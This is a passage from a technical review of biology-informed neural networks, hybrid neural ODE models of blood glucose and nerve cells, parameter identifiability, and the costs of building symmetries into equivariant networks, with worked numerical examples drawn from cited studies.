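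Many networks also use only lists of the genes in each pathway and leave out how those genes affect one another. *Biological Pathway Informed Models with Graph Attention Networks (GATs)*, a 2025 workshop paper, includes whether one gene activates or inhibits another and reports much better generalization than plain networks. Plain networks differ from the pathway model in more than their biology, so a randomized version of that model would be a more informative comparison.

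### Studies in which real pathways did better

Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, had already tested P-NET with shuffled connections and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained 30 networks with Reactome's connections and 30 with random ones, each from different starting weights. The networks with Reactome's connections scored significantly higher on the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model finds positive cases without mislabelling negative ones.

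All of those networks used the same split of patients, with 102 in the test group. The 30 runs show that chance differences in starting weights don't explain the result, but testing on another 102 patients might have given a different one. Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients, and P-NET's real wiring scored slightly higher than all three shuffled versions, by 0.003 to 0.012. The two studies are compatible if Reactome gives P-NET a small advantage.

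Pedersen and colleagues describe shuffling the connections while keeping their total number, whereas Caranzano and colleagues also kept the size of each pathway. Such choices can matter a lot. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared a network wired like the fly's motion-detecting circuits with random networks. The apparent advantage of the fly's wiring changed substantially when the random networks kept each neuron's number of connections and both kinds of network started training on equal terms.

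In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), unrestricted rewiring produced the most accurate networks, but it added many long connections that would take a lot of resources in a real brain. When rewiring preserved the distribution of connection lengths, the networks always did slightly worse than the real wiring.

The strongest evidence for built-in biology comes from a much larger study. Ghosh Dastidar, Fridell and colleagues (2025), in *Prior knowledge informs graph neural networks to improve phenotype prediction from proteomics*, used blood proteins from nearly 37,000 participants in the UK Biobank to predict HbA1c, a marker of diabetes. Their networks connect each protein to the sets that list it in Gene Ontology, another database. As a control, they swapped the proteins' names before building the network, which left its shape unchanged.

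A small network with the real protein sets beat the same network with shuffled sets, however much training data it had. A larger network beat its shuffled version when trained on a quarter or half of the data, but the two performed almost identically when trained on all of it. Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues suggest that a large network with enough data can learn the relationships on its own.

Scarce data alone cannot explain why this result differs from the earlier ties. Thirteen of the 15 networks that Caranzano and colleagues tested had fewer than 1,300 samples, while a quarter of the UK Biobank training data was 5,858 people. If built-in biology always helped most when data were scarcest, those 13 networks should have gained the most. Perhaps the networks had too little data to learn more than the effects of a few strong genes, or too few test patients to show a benefit.

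The wiring can also change predictions for individual patients when it barely affects the average score. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a graph network that used a different database of gene relationships. Their scores were close, 0.89 and 0.86, but the predicted chance that the cancer had spread differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 patients. Some errors persisted whatever the starting weights, so retraining the same network would not have exposed them.

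### Adding false connections

A shuffle replaces all the knowledge at once, while a real database is more likely to contain some false connections and lack some true ones. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false connections using LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals pass through a cell. They added 100 random connections to the network's biological wiring and checked whether training would shrink the weights of the added connections.

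They used one artificial data set and two from macrophages, a type of immune cell. For each, they tried three strengths of an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights to the loss and so pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They trained 50 networks for each of the nine combinations of data set and penalty strength.

In seven of the nine cases, the false connections had smaller weights than the database's own connections, which suggests that training on the data could partly separate real connections from false ones. The exceptions were the two weaker penalties on the larger macrophage data set, and one of those gave the best predictions for that data set. An engineer who chose the penalty by accuracy there would therefore have kept false connections weighted at least as heavily as the database's own.

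Training cannot repair a missing connection, because the mask holds its weight at zero. Nordenstorm and colleagues conclude that builders can include uncertain connections without much harm. But their measure compares the false connections only with the rest of the network, so a network could score well even if training also shrank many real connections.

### Explanations read from the wiring

After training the network, researchers can score each gene or pathway by importance and look for biological causes among the highest scorers. If the top genes are already known to play a part in the disease, this can look like confirmation that the network has learned real biology.

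Caranzano and colleagues checked whether that confirmation depends on real pathways. According to a separate database, 21 of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG were related to tumours, compared with 20 of 100 in the randomized version. Both versions of PINNet gave significantly more importance to known Alzheimer's genes than to other genes. Plausible biomarkers are therefore no better than accuracy as evidence that the wiring is right.

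This test concerned the input features, which keep their correct names when the pathways are randomized, but the names of the pathway nodes become false. In the randomized toy network, a researcher might correctly find that gene A matters and then wrongly credit pathway P, whose node now combines A with D. The researchers could not run a fair test on PathCNN because its explanations consist of whole pathways, and a shuffled pathway has no biological meaning.

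Gene scores can be informative when the data contain a real signal. Miller and colleagues changed the mutation rate of a single gene in half of their samples, and whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. In data from real patients, adding inherited mutations moved *BRCA2*, a gene with an established link to the spread of prostate cancer, from 388th to 78th out of 4,854 genes. The predictions did not become more accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improved ranking.

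Pathway scores are less dependable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but in two layers the pathway that ranked first in the published network usually ranked second. For DTox, another biology-based network, the importance scores from two training runs could agree almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) or be almost exactly reversed (−0.98).

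Importance scores can be repeatable and still be wrong. Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly, so any difference in importance between nodes had to come from the wiring. Some nodes consistently scored much higher than others. The researchers then trained P-NET on real inputs with the patients' outcomes shuffled, which removed any real relationship between the two. The importance scores were again repeatable and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the unshuffled data. Nodes that received information from more of the network tended to score higher regardless of the data.

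The researchers could therefore correct the scores by comparing each node's importance with its importance when the network was trained on shuffled outcomes. *AR*, the gene for the male hormone receptor, remained important in prostate cancer. *TP53*, which has many functions and connections, scored lower than its position in the network alone would predict. Across four types of cancer, the uncorrected scores were suspiciously similar, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. Correction reduced these to between −0.02 and 0.47. Of 25 biology-based models the researchers reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly to check its explanations, and only one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

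Even correct wiring does not guarantee a correct explanation. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a 2026 preprint by Caranzano, Sanavia and colleagues, used a "teacher" network with known weights to generate noiseless data, then trained a "student" with identical wiring to reproduce it. The student could predict the teacher's outputs perfectly and still have the wrong weights and pathway activity.

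This can happen in the toy network because the database lists gene B in both pathways. Suppose B really acts through P, so that P = A + B and Q = C + D, and the risk is P + Q. A student could instead learn P = A and Q = B + C + D, which gives the same risk for every patient. If only B is mutated, the student attributes the patient's risk to Q when the cause is P. More data would not help, as with compensation in a hybrid model, but here the structure has no errors.

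Measuring what happens between the genes and the outcome can help. In *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) used maize plants' DNA to predict when they would flower. Their network had a node for each of about 1,000 genes. The values of the most influential nodes correlated with the measured activity of their genes, although the network had not been trained on those measurements. Some correlation was likely because each node received only DNA markers that the researchers had already linked to its gene's activity.

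## Hybrid models of blood sugar and nerve cells

Pathway databases list which parts of a cell affect one another, but usually not how fast. For some processes, biologists know enough about the speeds to write differential equations, and a neural network can supply the rates they don't know. Researchers call these hybrid models universal differential equations or hybrid neural ordinary differential equations (ODEs).

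Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, give a general form that covers many of them. Slightly simplified, it is

ds/dt = m(s, x; β) + f(s, x, z)

Here s is the set of quantities the model tracks, such as glucose in the blood, and x is the set of outside inputs, such as food and insulin. The hand-written part is m, and β is its set of parameters, such as how fast the gut absorbs sugar. The network f adds a correction to each quantity's rate of change. It can also use extra variables z, which have no assigned meaning. Another network can make β vary over time, as the LSTM did in the river models.

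Training adjusts the networks' weights and the constants β, but it cannot change the form of m. Engineers can also restrict which quantities may influence which by giving the network only the permitted inputs. This works like the mask in a pathway network.

### Forecasts for people with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it by pump or injection. Exercise can then push their blood sugar dangerously low. To decide whether to eat something or reduce the insulin, they need to know how each would affect their blood sugar.

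Zou and colleagues started from the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how sugar moves from the stomach to the blood and tissues, and how insulin moves from under the skin to the blood and liver. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved it as a substitute for pre-clinical trials of artificial pancreas software. But the simulator leaves out several processes that exercise triggers, and its constants stay fixed even though sleep, stress and hormones change how a person responds.

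The patient data came from a study of 497 adults with type 1 diabetes. The researchers selected 143 exercise sessions by 78 people. Each model received four hours of records on glucose, insulin, food, heart rate and steps, and then predicted glucose for the 30 minutes after exercise. The models ranged from rigid to flexible:

| Model | What people fixed | What training could change |
|---|---|---|
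| Simulator | All the equations | The constants |
| Varying constants | A shorter set of equations | The constants, which could change over time |
| Varying constants plus correction | The same equations, and which quantities influence which | The constants and a correction to each rate |
| Mechanistic neural ODE | Only which quantities influence which | Every rate |
| Plain neural ODE | No biology | Every rate and every influence |

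They also trained four other kinds of network with no biology built in, including an LSTM. The hybrids generally predicted glucose more accurately than either the simulator or the plain networks.

The researchers then tested whether the models could predict how actions affect glucose. They made three copies of each session and changed what happened after the exercise. In one version of the test, they added 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate. In others, they added different amounts of insulin, compared food with insulin, or changed the heart rate. The model had to pick the copy with the highest average glucose, so random guessing would be wrong 67% of the time.

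The hybrids made more mistakes as they became more flexible. For most of the hybrids and plain networks, the difference from guessing was not statistically significant. In one example, a mechanistic neural ODE predicted that carbohydrate would lower blood sugar, so it picked the copy with no food. A person who relied on that model while their blood sugar was falling might avoid the snack they needed.

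### Why the forecasts were still good

People with diabetes often take insulin just before or with a meal. A network trained on data where the two occur together can predict the usual change in blood sugar without learning that the meal raises it and the insulin lowers it.

Zou and colleagues reproduced the problem with an artificial system:

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

The first input, x₁, raises y the way food raises glucose, and the second, x₂, lowers it the way insulin does. In the training data, x₂ was 1.5 times x₁, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

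Suppose a network learned dy/dt = −y − 2x₁ + x₂ instead, which reverses the sign of both effects. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 1.5, the inputs contribute −0.5 to the rate in both equations. The two equations agree almost as closely at every other point in the data, so their forecasts are nearly identical. But if someone raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ alone, y eventually rises by 1 in the real system and falls by 2 in the network's equation.

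The simulator avoids this error because its equations fix the direction of each effect. A mechanistic neural ODE specifies only that insulin affects glucose, so it can still learn, wrongly, that insulin raises it. On the artificial data, this hybrid and the plain networks often ranked the actions wrongly when trained on forecasts alone.

### Teaching the model which action has the larger effect

Doctors may not know exactly how much a meal will raise a patient's glucose, but they know that a larger meal will raise it more. Zou and colleagues added this knowledge to the loss:

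loss = (1 − α) × (forecast error) + α × (ranking error)

The model simulates the three actions, and the softmax formula converts their average glucose levels into probabilities that add up to 1. The ranking error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the action that experts expect to produce the highest average glucose. If the inputs to softmax are 0, 1 and 2 in the expected order, that probability is 0.67 and the error is 0.41. If the order is reversed, the error is 2.41.

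With this loss, all the hybrids and plain networks ranked actions more accurately. The hybrids' forecasts stayed about as good over a wide range of α, while the plain networks' forecasts changed more with α. Setting α to 1, which removes the forecast error from the loss, made every model's forecasts worse.

Some of the improvement carried over to combinations of actions that the ranking error had not included. The researchers trained models on rankings for food alone and insulin alone, then tested them on 45 grams of carbohydrate with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. For moderate values of α, most models ranked these combinations more accurately than without the added loss.

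The ranking error is a soft constraint that depends on the experts being right. It assumes, for example, that more intense exercise leads to higher average glucose over the next half hour, and it applies the same ranking to every patient. The test used rankings from the same experts, since nobody had given the patients the three alternatives and measured the results. If the experts were wrong about a group of patients, a model that made the same mistake would still score well.

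The order of the effects also does not show how large each one is. Doubling the gaps between the scores in the example above reduces the ranking error from 0.41 to 0.14, so a large α could reward a model for exaggerating the effects unless the forecast error prevents it.

To test the effect of wrong rankings, the researchers corrupted 5, 10 or 20% of those used to train the mechanistic neural ODE. Its rankings became less accurate as the corruption increased, and at high levels a large weight on the ranking error (α) made them worse. Even then, any weight was better than none. But these errors were random, so the correct examples could partly counteract them, whereas a mistaken belief about one kind of exercise would affect every example of it in the same direction.

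### Removing unnecessary parts of the simulator

A hand-written model can also contain more biology than the data can support. The simulator has over 20 quantities that nobody measures directly. Once networks calculate the rates, some of these quantities may be unnecessary and may make overfitting more likely.

*Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* (Zou and Tian, 2025) presents a way to remove unneeded connections from hybrid models. The method first merges quantities that influence one another in a loop. It then adds shortcuts that skip intermediate steps, but none that link inputs such as food directly to glucose. Finally, a penalty on the strength of each connection pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

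They tested it on exercise sessions from 105 patients, this time predicting glucose for an hour from the start of exercise. Errors are in milligrams per decilitre:

| Version of the mechanistic neural ODE | Typical error | Worst-case error | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 36.19 | 189.6 | 10,684 |
| Pruned with expert knowledge | 36.58 | 183.3 | 6,956 |
| Best of several random prunings | 35.78 | 184.8 | 8,955 |
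| Pruned by the new method | 35.22 | 123.4 | 7,551 |

The new method reduced the typical error by less than 3%, and random pruning achieved part of that. More impressively, the method cut the worst-case error by about a third, and random pruning did not come close to that.

The method also removed the feedback loops for glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Zou and Tian suggest that these patients' glucagon response may fail during exercise, as it does in other episodes of low blood sugar. But the method may have removed these loops only because the data contained too little information about them. Zou and Tian warn that networks with different connections can make the same predictions, so their method cannot identify the true connections. They also tested only forecasts, so the pruned model could still get the direction of insulin's effect wrong.

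### Nerve cells with slightly wrong channels

Hybrid models of nerve cells have given more encouraging results. A nerve cell produces electrical spikes when charged particles flow through channels in its membrane. The standard description, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, gives the voltage V as

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current the experimenter injects. The other terms are the currents through sodium, potassium and leak channels. Each g is a channel's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which its current changes direction. The gates m, h and n range from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The potassium gate follows

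dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n)/τ(V)

so it moves towards the level n∞ at a speed set by τ, and both depend on the voltage.

In *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (June 2026), Beck, Deistler and colleagues replaced the functions n∞ and τ with a network and kept the rest of the equation. They trained it on one simulated 50-millisecond voltage recording. The training data did not include the gate's position, but the network recovered both functions accurately over the voltages the cell had often reached. The model also predicted the response to currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes after training only at 15.

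The researchers then made the hand-written part wrong by adding random errors to the parameters of the known channels, which were sodium and leak in this test. They kept the recording from the correct model. The errors had a scaled standard deviation of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05, which is roughly 1, 2 or 5% if the scale is each parameter's own value. They ran each condition 20 times and counted a run as successful if its voltage error was below 2 millivolts.

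| Size of parameter errors | Successful runs | Voltage error in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 0.63 mV |
| 0.01 | 70% | 0.57 mV |
| 0.02 | 70% | 0.46 mV |
| 0.05 | 50% | 1.03 mV |

The successful runs reproduced the voltage well even with the largest parameter errors. The failed runs usually produced no spikes or very weak ones, so an engineer could recognise them and start again. Each attempt took only about ten minutes. The wrong parameters did not cause all the failures, since 15% of runs failed even with correct parameters. In a separate test with correct parameters, almost every network with at least 64 units per layer succeeded in all its runs.

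Beck and colleagues conclude that the network can compensate for errors in the known channels. A good match to the voltage therefore does not show that the potassium gate is correct. Suppose that at some moment the true sodium current is 400 units inward and the potassium current is 380 outward. If the model's sodium conductance is 5% too high, its sodium current is 420, so the potassium current must rise to 400 to keep the voltage correct. For that, n⁴ must be about 5% too high. Because of the fourth power, n needs to be only 1.3% too high, a small error in the recovered gate.

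### Why the nerve cell was a more forgiving case

The errors in the neuron test were small and affected only numerical values. The hand-written equation still had the right channels, and its potassium term had the correct form, conductance and reversal voltage. The network could change only how the gate responded to voltage, within limits that kept n∞ between 0 and 1 and τ positive. In the mechanistic neural ODE for blood sugar, networks supplied every rate.

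The nerve-cell recording was also more informative than the blood-sugar data. The voltage swept through a wide range with every spike, and the model had 500 time steps of data. Each blood-sugar session had only six readings in the forecast period, and the inputs that mattered most tended to change together. Real nerve recordings would be harder to use than these simulated ones, because researchers may not know which channels a cell has.

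Even in the simulation, the sodium channel was harder to recover than the potassium channel. The sodium current depends on the product m³h, so m = 0.5 with h = 0.8 gives the same current as m = 0.6 with h = 0.46. The m and h gates move at different speeds, which helps separate them, but the network's estimate of m's speed was noticeably off at some voltages.

In another experiment, Beck and colleagues simulated a neuron with 154 connected compartments, then modelled it with only one compartment and used a network to supply the current from the missing 153. The hybrid closely reproduced the voltage and the missing current, and smaller versions ran up to about ten times faster than the full simulation. The network's internal variables summarise the combined effect of the missing compartments, and the researchers do not interpret them as biological quantities.

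### Whether the data can determine a parameter

A parameter is *identifiable* if the data can determine its value. The form of the model can make some parameters unidentifiable even with perfect data, as Loman and colleagues proved for one class of hybrids. Others are unidentifiable in practice because the measurements are too few, too noisy or too similar.

The artificial food-and-insulin system can show how researchers test for this. For simplicity, suppose the output is y = px₁ + qx₂, and an engineer measures it at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.5 and at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. The *sensitivity* of an output to a parameter is how much the output changes when the parameter increases slightly. The sensitivities to p are 1 and 2, and those to q are 1.5 and 3. Since the sensitivity to q is 1.5 times the sensitivity to p in both measurements, increasing p by 1.5 has the same effect on them as increasing q by 1.

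The Fisher information matrix combines these sensitivities. With equal noise in both measurements, it is proportional to

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | 1² + 2² = 5 | 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 7.5 |
| **q** | 7.5 | 1.5² + 3² = 11.25 |

The matrix's determinant is 5 × 11.25 − 7.5² = 0, so it has no inverse, and the engineer cannot calculate confidence intervals for p and q. Repeating the same measurements doesn't help. Adding a single measurement with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, such as a snack without insulin, raises the top-left entry to 6 and the determinant to 11.25, so the data can now determine both parameters.

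Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (August 2026) extended this check to the network's weights in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*. They considered only networks with at least four measurements per trainable parameter, then ranked them by accuracy, simplicity and the width of their confidence intervals.

One of their tests used a simulated epidemic in which the transmission rate changed over time. The models were given only the number of infected people and had to infer the transmission rate. A conventional hybrid with 34 trainable parameters matched the epidemic's course to within 1.10%, but its estimate of the transmission rate was off by 20.35%. The hybrid chosen by the new method had eight parameters, and its estimate was off by 0.16%.

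Network size does not fully explain the difference, because the conventional search also tried a network of the size the new method selected and did not recover the transmission rate nearly as well. The two methods also used different training algorithms, and the new one searched more widely for the best parameters.

The choice of experiments greatly affected how precisely the parameters could be estimated. With 60 measurements from one epidemic, the widest confidence interval was 1,757% of the parameter's value. Following the epidemic for longer, with 80 measurements, reduced this to 474%. Splitting 80 measurements between two epidemics with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%.

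Other work in systems biology points to the same difficulty. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto cite an earlier finding that a flexible network can make the hand-written part of a hybrid model harder to identify, as well as reviews that list sparse data, uncertainty and interpretability as open problems for universal differential equations.

### When a biological parameter has no true value

None of the four systems in the August paper was used to test a hybrid whose hand-written mechanism was wrong. If the mechanism is wrong, a parameter may have no correct value to learn from the data.

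In the UVA/Padova simulator, for instance, the uptake of glucose by tissues levels off as glucose rises. Suppose the true uptake is 10G/(5 + G), where G is the glucose level in arbitrary units, but a biologist writes it as kG, with k constant. To match the true uptake, k would have to be 1 at G = 5, where uptake is 5, and 0.5 at G = 15, where uptake is 7.5. No single value of k describes the patient's tissues, even though the biologist may think of k as a property of them.

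Adding a flexible network f, so that uptake is kG + f(G), corrects the predictions but leaves k meaningless, like the slope in the toy problem. The biologist could penalise large corrections so that the data determine k, but the estimate would then depend on the patient's glucose levels. It would be near 1 for a patient who stayed around 5 and near 0.5 for one who stayed around 15, so a doctor might conclude that the second patient absorbs glucose half as well as the first, although their tissues are identical. Fitting k separately to low and high readings from the same patient would reveal the error, much as Fock refitted a model to parts of a recording.

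## A symmetry the task does not have

The hybrid models of blood sugar and nerve cells contained networks that could offset errors in the hand-written equations. But when a symmetry built into a network's architecture is wrong, the network makes mistakes that no training can remove. An engineer can sometimes calculate how many before training begins.

### Invariance and equivariance

A symmetry is a change to the input that affects the correct output in a known way. Let g be the change, such as turning a picture upside down, and gx the changed input. A function f is *invariant* to g if the change makes no difference to its output:

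f(gx) = f(x)

It is *equivariant* if its output changes along with the input:

f(gx) = g f(x)

A program that names the animal in a photograph should be invariant to rotation, but one that draws an arrow from a dog to its ball should be equivariant, because the arrow has to turn with the photograph.

An architecture can guarantee either property whatever its weights are. Suppose v is any network and g is a half-turn, so applying g twice restores the original picture. The sum v(x) + v(gx) is invariant, because turning the picture only swaps the two terms. If v outputs arrows, the difference v(x) − v(gx) is equivariant, because turning the picture changes the sign of the difference, and a half-turn reverses an arrow.

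Engineers usually build in a symmetry by making a layer reuse its weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the layer's output. Rotation-equivariant networks also apply rotated copies of each filter. Reusing weights leaves fewer of them to learn, so these networks often need less data.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose turning a picture of a 6 upside down gives a picture of a 9. Among these pictures, 60% are 6s and 40% are 9s. A network invariant to half-turns must give both pictures the same label, so it is wrong 40% of the time if it answers "6" and 60% of the time if it answers "9". Answering "6" at random with probability q gives an error of 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), which is never below 0.4. The constraint holds for every setting of the weights, so neither more data nor longer training can bring the error below 40%.

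A network that predicts a number has a similar limit. If it has to output the value written in the picture, it must choose one number c for both, and its average squared error is

0.6(6 − c)² + 0.4(9 − c)²

The best choice is the average, c = 7.2, which leaves an error of 2.16. That is the variance of the correct answers.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved the general result. They group the inputs into *orbits*, each containing all the versions of one input that the symmetry treats as equivalent. For an invariant classifier,

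lowest error = sum over orbits of (probability of the orbit) × (share of it without its most common label)

For an invariant network that predicts numbers, the second factor becomes the variance of the correct answers within each orbit. For an equivariant network, the correct answers must first be transformed back to a common orientation. Suppose a robot should push right whether it sees a scene or its mirror image, but its network must reverse the push when the image is reversed. Undoing the reversal changes the correct answer for the mirror image from right to left. Right and left average to zero, so the answer with the lowest squared error is not to push.

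### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

A symmetry can suit some inputs and not others. For each input and each transformation, Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The symmetry is *correct* if the transformed input can occur in the data and its correct output is the one the symmetry requires. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8.
- It is *incorrect* if the transformed input can occur but needs a different output, as with a 6.
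- It is *extrinsic* if the transformed input never occurs. An upside-down 4 is not a digit anyone writes.

Only incorrect symmetry raises the lowest possible error. One test of this used printed digits and a network invariant to quarter-turns and reflections. A 9 turned upside down looks much like a 6, so the network should get half of the 6s and 9s wrong. These make up a fifth of the digits, so its accuracy should not exceed 90%. It scored 92.5%, probably because a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary network scored 96.6%. The invariant network recognised only 63% of the 6s but 98% of the 7s, a difference the overall score hides.

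They also trained a simulated robot arm to imitate demonstrations of two tasks: stacking a triangle on a cube, and pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Mirroring the scene should mirror the arm's action in the stacking task but not in the pushing task. If stacking makes up a fraction c of the trials, a mirror-equivariant network can succeed in at most 0.5 + 0.5c of all trials, or 75% when the tasks are equally common. Its measured success rates closely followed this formula, while an ordinary network's success rate stayed about the same for every mix of tasks.

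Extrinsic symmetry can also do harm, even though it does not force any errors. In another version of the sorting task, the left and right sides of the table had different sets of grey shades, so a mirrored scene could never occur. The equivariant network could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side, and it succeeded in 71.5% of trials. An ordinary network, which can recognise left and right directly, succeeded in 99.5%.

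### A robot shown reflected images

Some of the same researchers had compared incorrect and extrinsic symmetry a year earlier in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022). The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents controlled a simulated robot gripper in five tasks: pulling blocks, pushing blocks, picking up a block, opening a drawer and putting a block in a bowl.

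At each step, the agent received a colour and depth image from a fixed camera. It then chose how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to turn it and how wide to open it. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The agent started with 20 to 100 expert demonstrations, depending on the task. One version of the agent used a network equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections of the image, and the other used an ordinary convolutional network of about the same size.

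To make the symmetry incorrect, the researchers gave the image a 50% chance of being flipped left to right at every step, then a 50% chance of being flipped top to bottom. The objects did not move, so the correct action stayed the same. The equivariant agent could "barely learn", while the ordinary one still learned a useful policy.

A small calculation shows how severe the constraint is. Suppose the gripper should move 3 cm to the right and 2 cm forward. If the equivariant network answers (a, b) to the original image, it must answer (−a, b), (a, −b) and (−a, −b) to the three flipped ones. The correct answer is (3, 2) each time, so the average squared error is

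(a² + 9) + (b² + 4)

This measure is lowest when a and b are both zero, so the network does best by not moving the gripper horizontally, although it can still raise, lower, open and close it. The agents' training included a squared penalty for departing from the expert's actions. An ordinary network avoids this problem if it can tell which flips have occurred, perhaps from the slant of the camera's view.

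Without the random flips, the same equivariant architecture outperformed every alternative the researchers tried, even though its symmetry did not exactly match the images. The task had a real symmetry, but the camera viewed the table at an angle, so turning the objects on the table did not have the same effect as turning the picture. The built-in symmetry was extrinsic because the camera would never produce a turned picture.

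But the equivariant agent's performance fell as the researchers lowered the camera from directly overhead to 15 degrees above the table, especially below 30 degrees.

In a simpler test, networks had to work out which of eight rotations had been applied to three toy ducks. Wang and colleagues distorted the images in several ways that made the symmetry extrinsic, and the equivariant network beat the ordinary one each time, most clearly when data were scarce. Then they made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Reversing the sign doesn't change two of the eight rotations, 0 and 180 degrees, but for the other six an invariant network can be right only half the time. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. The measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

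### True symmetries that lower accuracy

Building a symmetry into a network can make its predictions worse even when the symmetry holds for every label, much as building in conservation of water did with river records that did not balance. A chair is still a chair when it lies on its side, but if every chair in a data set stands upright, orientation helps identify it, and a rotation-invariant network cannot use that information.

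*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this kind of imbalance. The researchers randomly rotate half of a data set, then train a small classifier to tell the rotated items from the untouched ones. If every orientation was equally common to begin with, the classifier can do no better than 50% on new items. A score near 100% means the objects have a usual orientation.

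The classifier scored 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories. An equivariant network identified 60% of these shapes correctly, and an ordinary network identified 78%. But when the researchers randomly rotated the test shapes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 17%. Rotation does not change an invariant network's answers, so which network is better depends on whether the shapes will be upright in use.

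The same test gave 98.3% for QM9, a set of small molecules, apparently because the software that generated the molecules aligned them. Despite the imbalance, the equivariant network's error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread, was less than half that of the ordinary network.

To explain the difference, Lawrence and colleagues measured how well orientation alone predicts the answer. For ModelNet40, it gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the molecular properties they checked, it reduced the error by only about 2 to 5%, so ignoring orientation does little harm for molecules. Small groups of atoms within the molecules also pointed in more varied directions than whole molecules did, which may be why a network that treats all directions alike still helps.

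### Letting a network break its symmetry

If an engineer is unsure about a symmetry, one option is to add an unrestricted part to each layer:

layer output = symmetric part + λ × unrestricted part

When λ = 0, the symmetry is exact. Otherwise the network can depart from it, which makes the hard constraint closer to a soft one. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes methods that use the unrestricted part only during training and reduce λ to zero by the end. This can make training easier, but the finished network is strictly symmetric again, so its lowest possible error is unchanged.

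Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, let each layer learn how far to relax. They proved that, under certain conditions, the final amount of relaxation cannot exceed a limit set by how far the layer's data depart from perfect symmetry. With perfectly symmetric data it falls to zero. These are their accuracies on ModelNet40:

| Network | Shapes randomly rotated | Shapes aligned |
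|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 68% | 68% |
| Relaxed only during training | 72% | 67% |
| Unrestricted part always allowed | 77% | 89% |
| Relaxation learned by each layer | 80% | 90% |

On aligned shapes, relaxing the symmetry only during training did not help, but keeping the unrestricted part raised accuracy by more than 20 points. On rotated shapes, the method with learned relaxation reduced the unrestricted parts to almost nothing, and the researchers then removed them.

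Another way to break a symmetry is through the inputs. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, compared several ways of doing this within one family of networks, so that other differences in design would not affect the results. In one version, the network received each point's coordinates as plain numbers, which told it where everything was but destroyed the equivariance. In another, it received a reference frame, a set of axes that turns with the object. The networks had to label the parts of shapes and predict how people would move:

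| Network | Shape score, aligned | Shape score, rotated | Motion error, original | Motion error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 84.3 | 84.2 | 5.43 | 5.42 |
| With plain coordinates | 85.3 | 36.7 | 5.37 | 46.69 |
| With a reference frame | 85.4 | 85.4 | 5.73 | 5.73 |

Plain coordinates improved the shape score by one point on aligned shapes but lowered it by 48 points on rotated ones. An engineer who tested only on aligned shapes would have seen the gain and missed the loss. The reference frame gave the same gain without the loss, but someone has to supply the object's true orientation whenever the network is used. The reference frame also made the motion predictions slightly worse, although it helped a little when the network also received velocities.

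### What a broken guarantee costs

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, found that changing an image's size by one pixel can accidentally break the symmetry of some networks. Many networks shrink an image by sampling patches k pixels wide at intervals of s pixels, starting from one corner. The patches fit an image i pixels wide exactly only when i − k is a multiple of s. With k = 3 and s = 2, a 33-pixel image fits, but a 32-pixel image has a strip left over at one edge. If the 32-pixel image is rotated by a quarter-turn, the network skips a different part of the picture, so its output can change.

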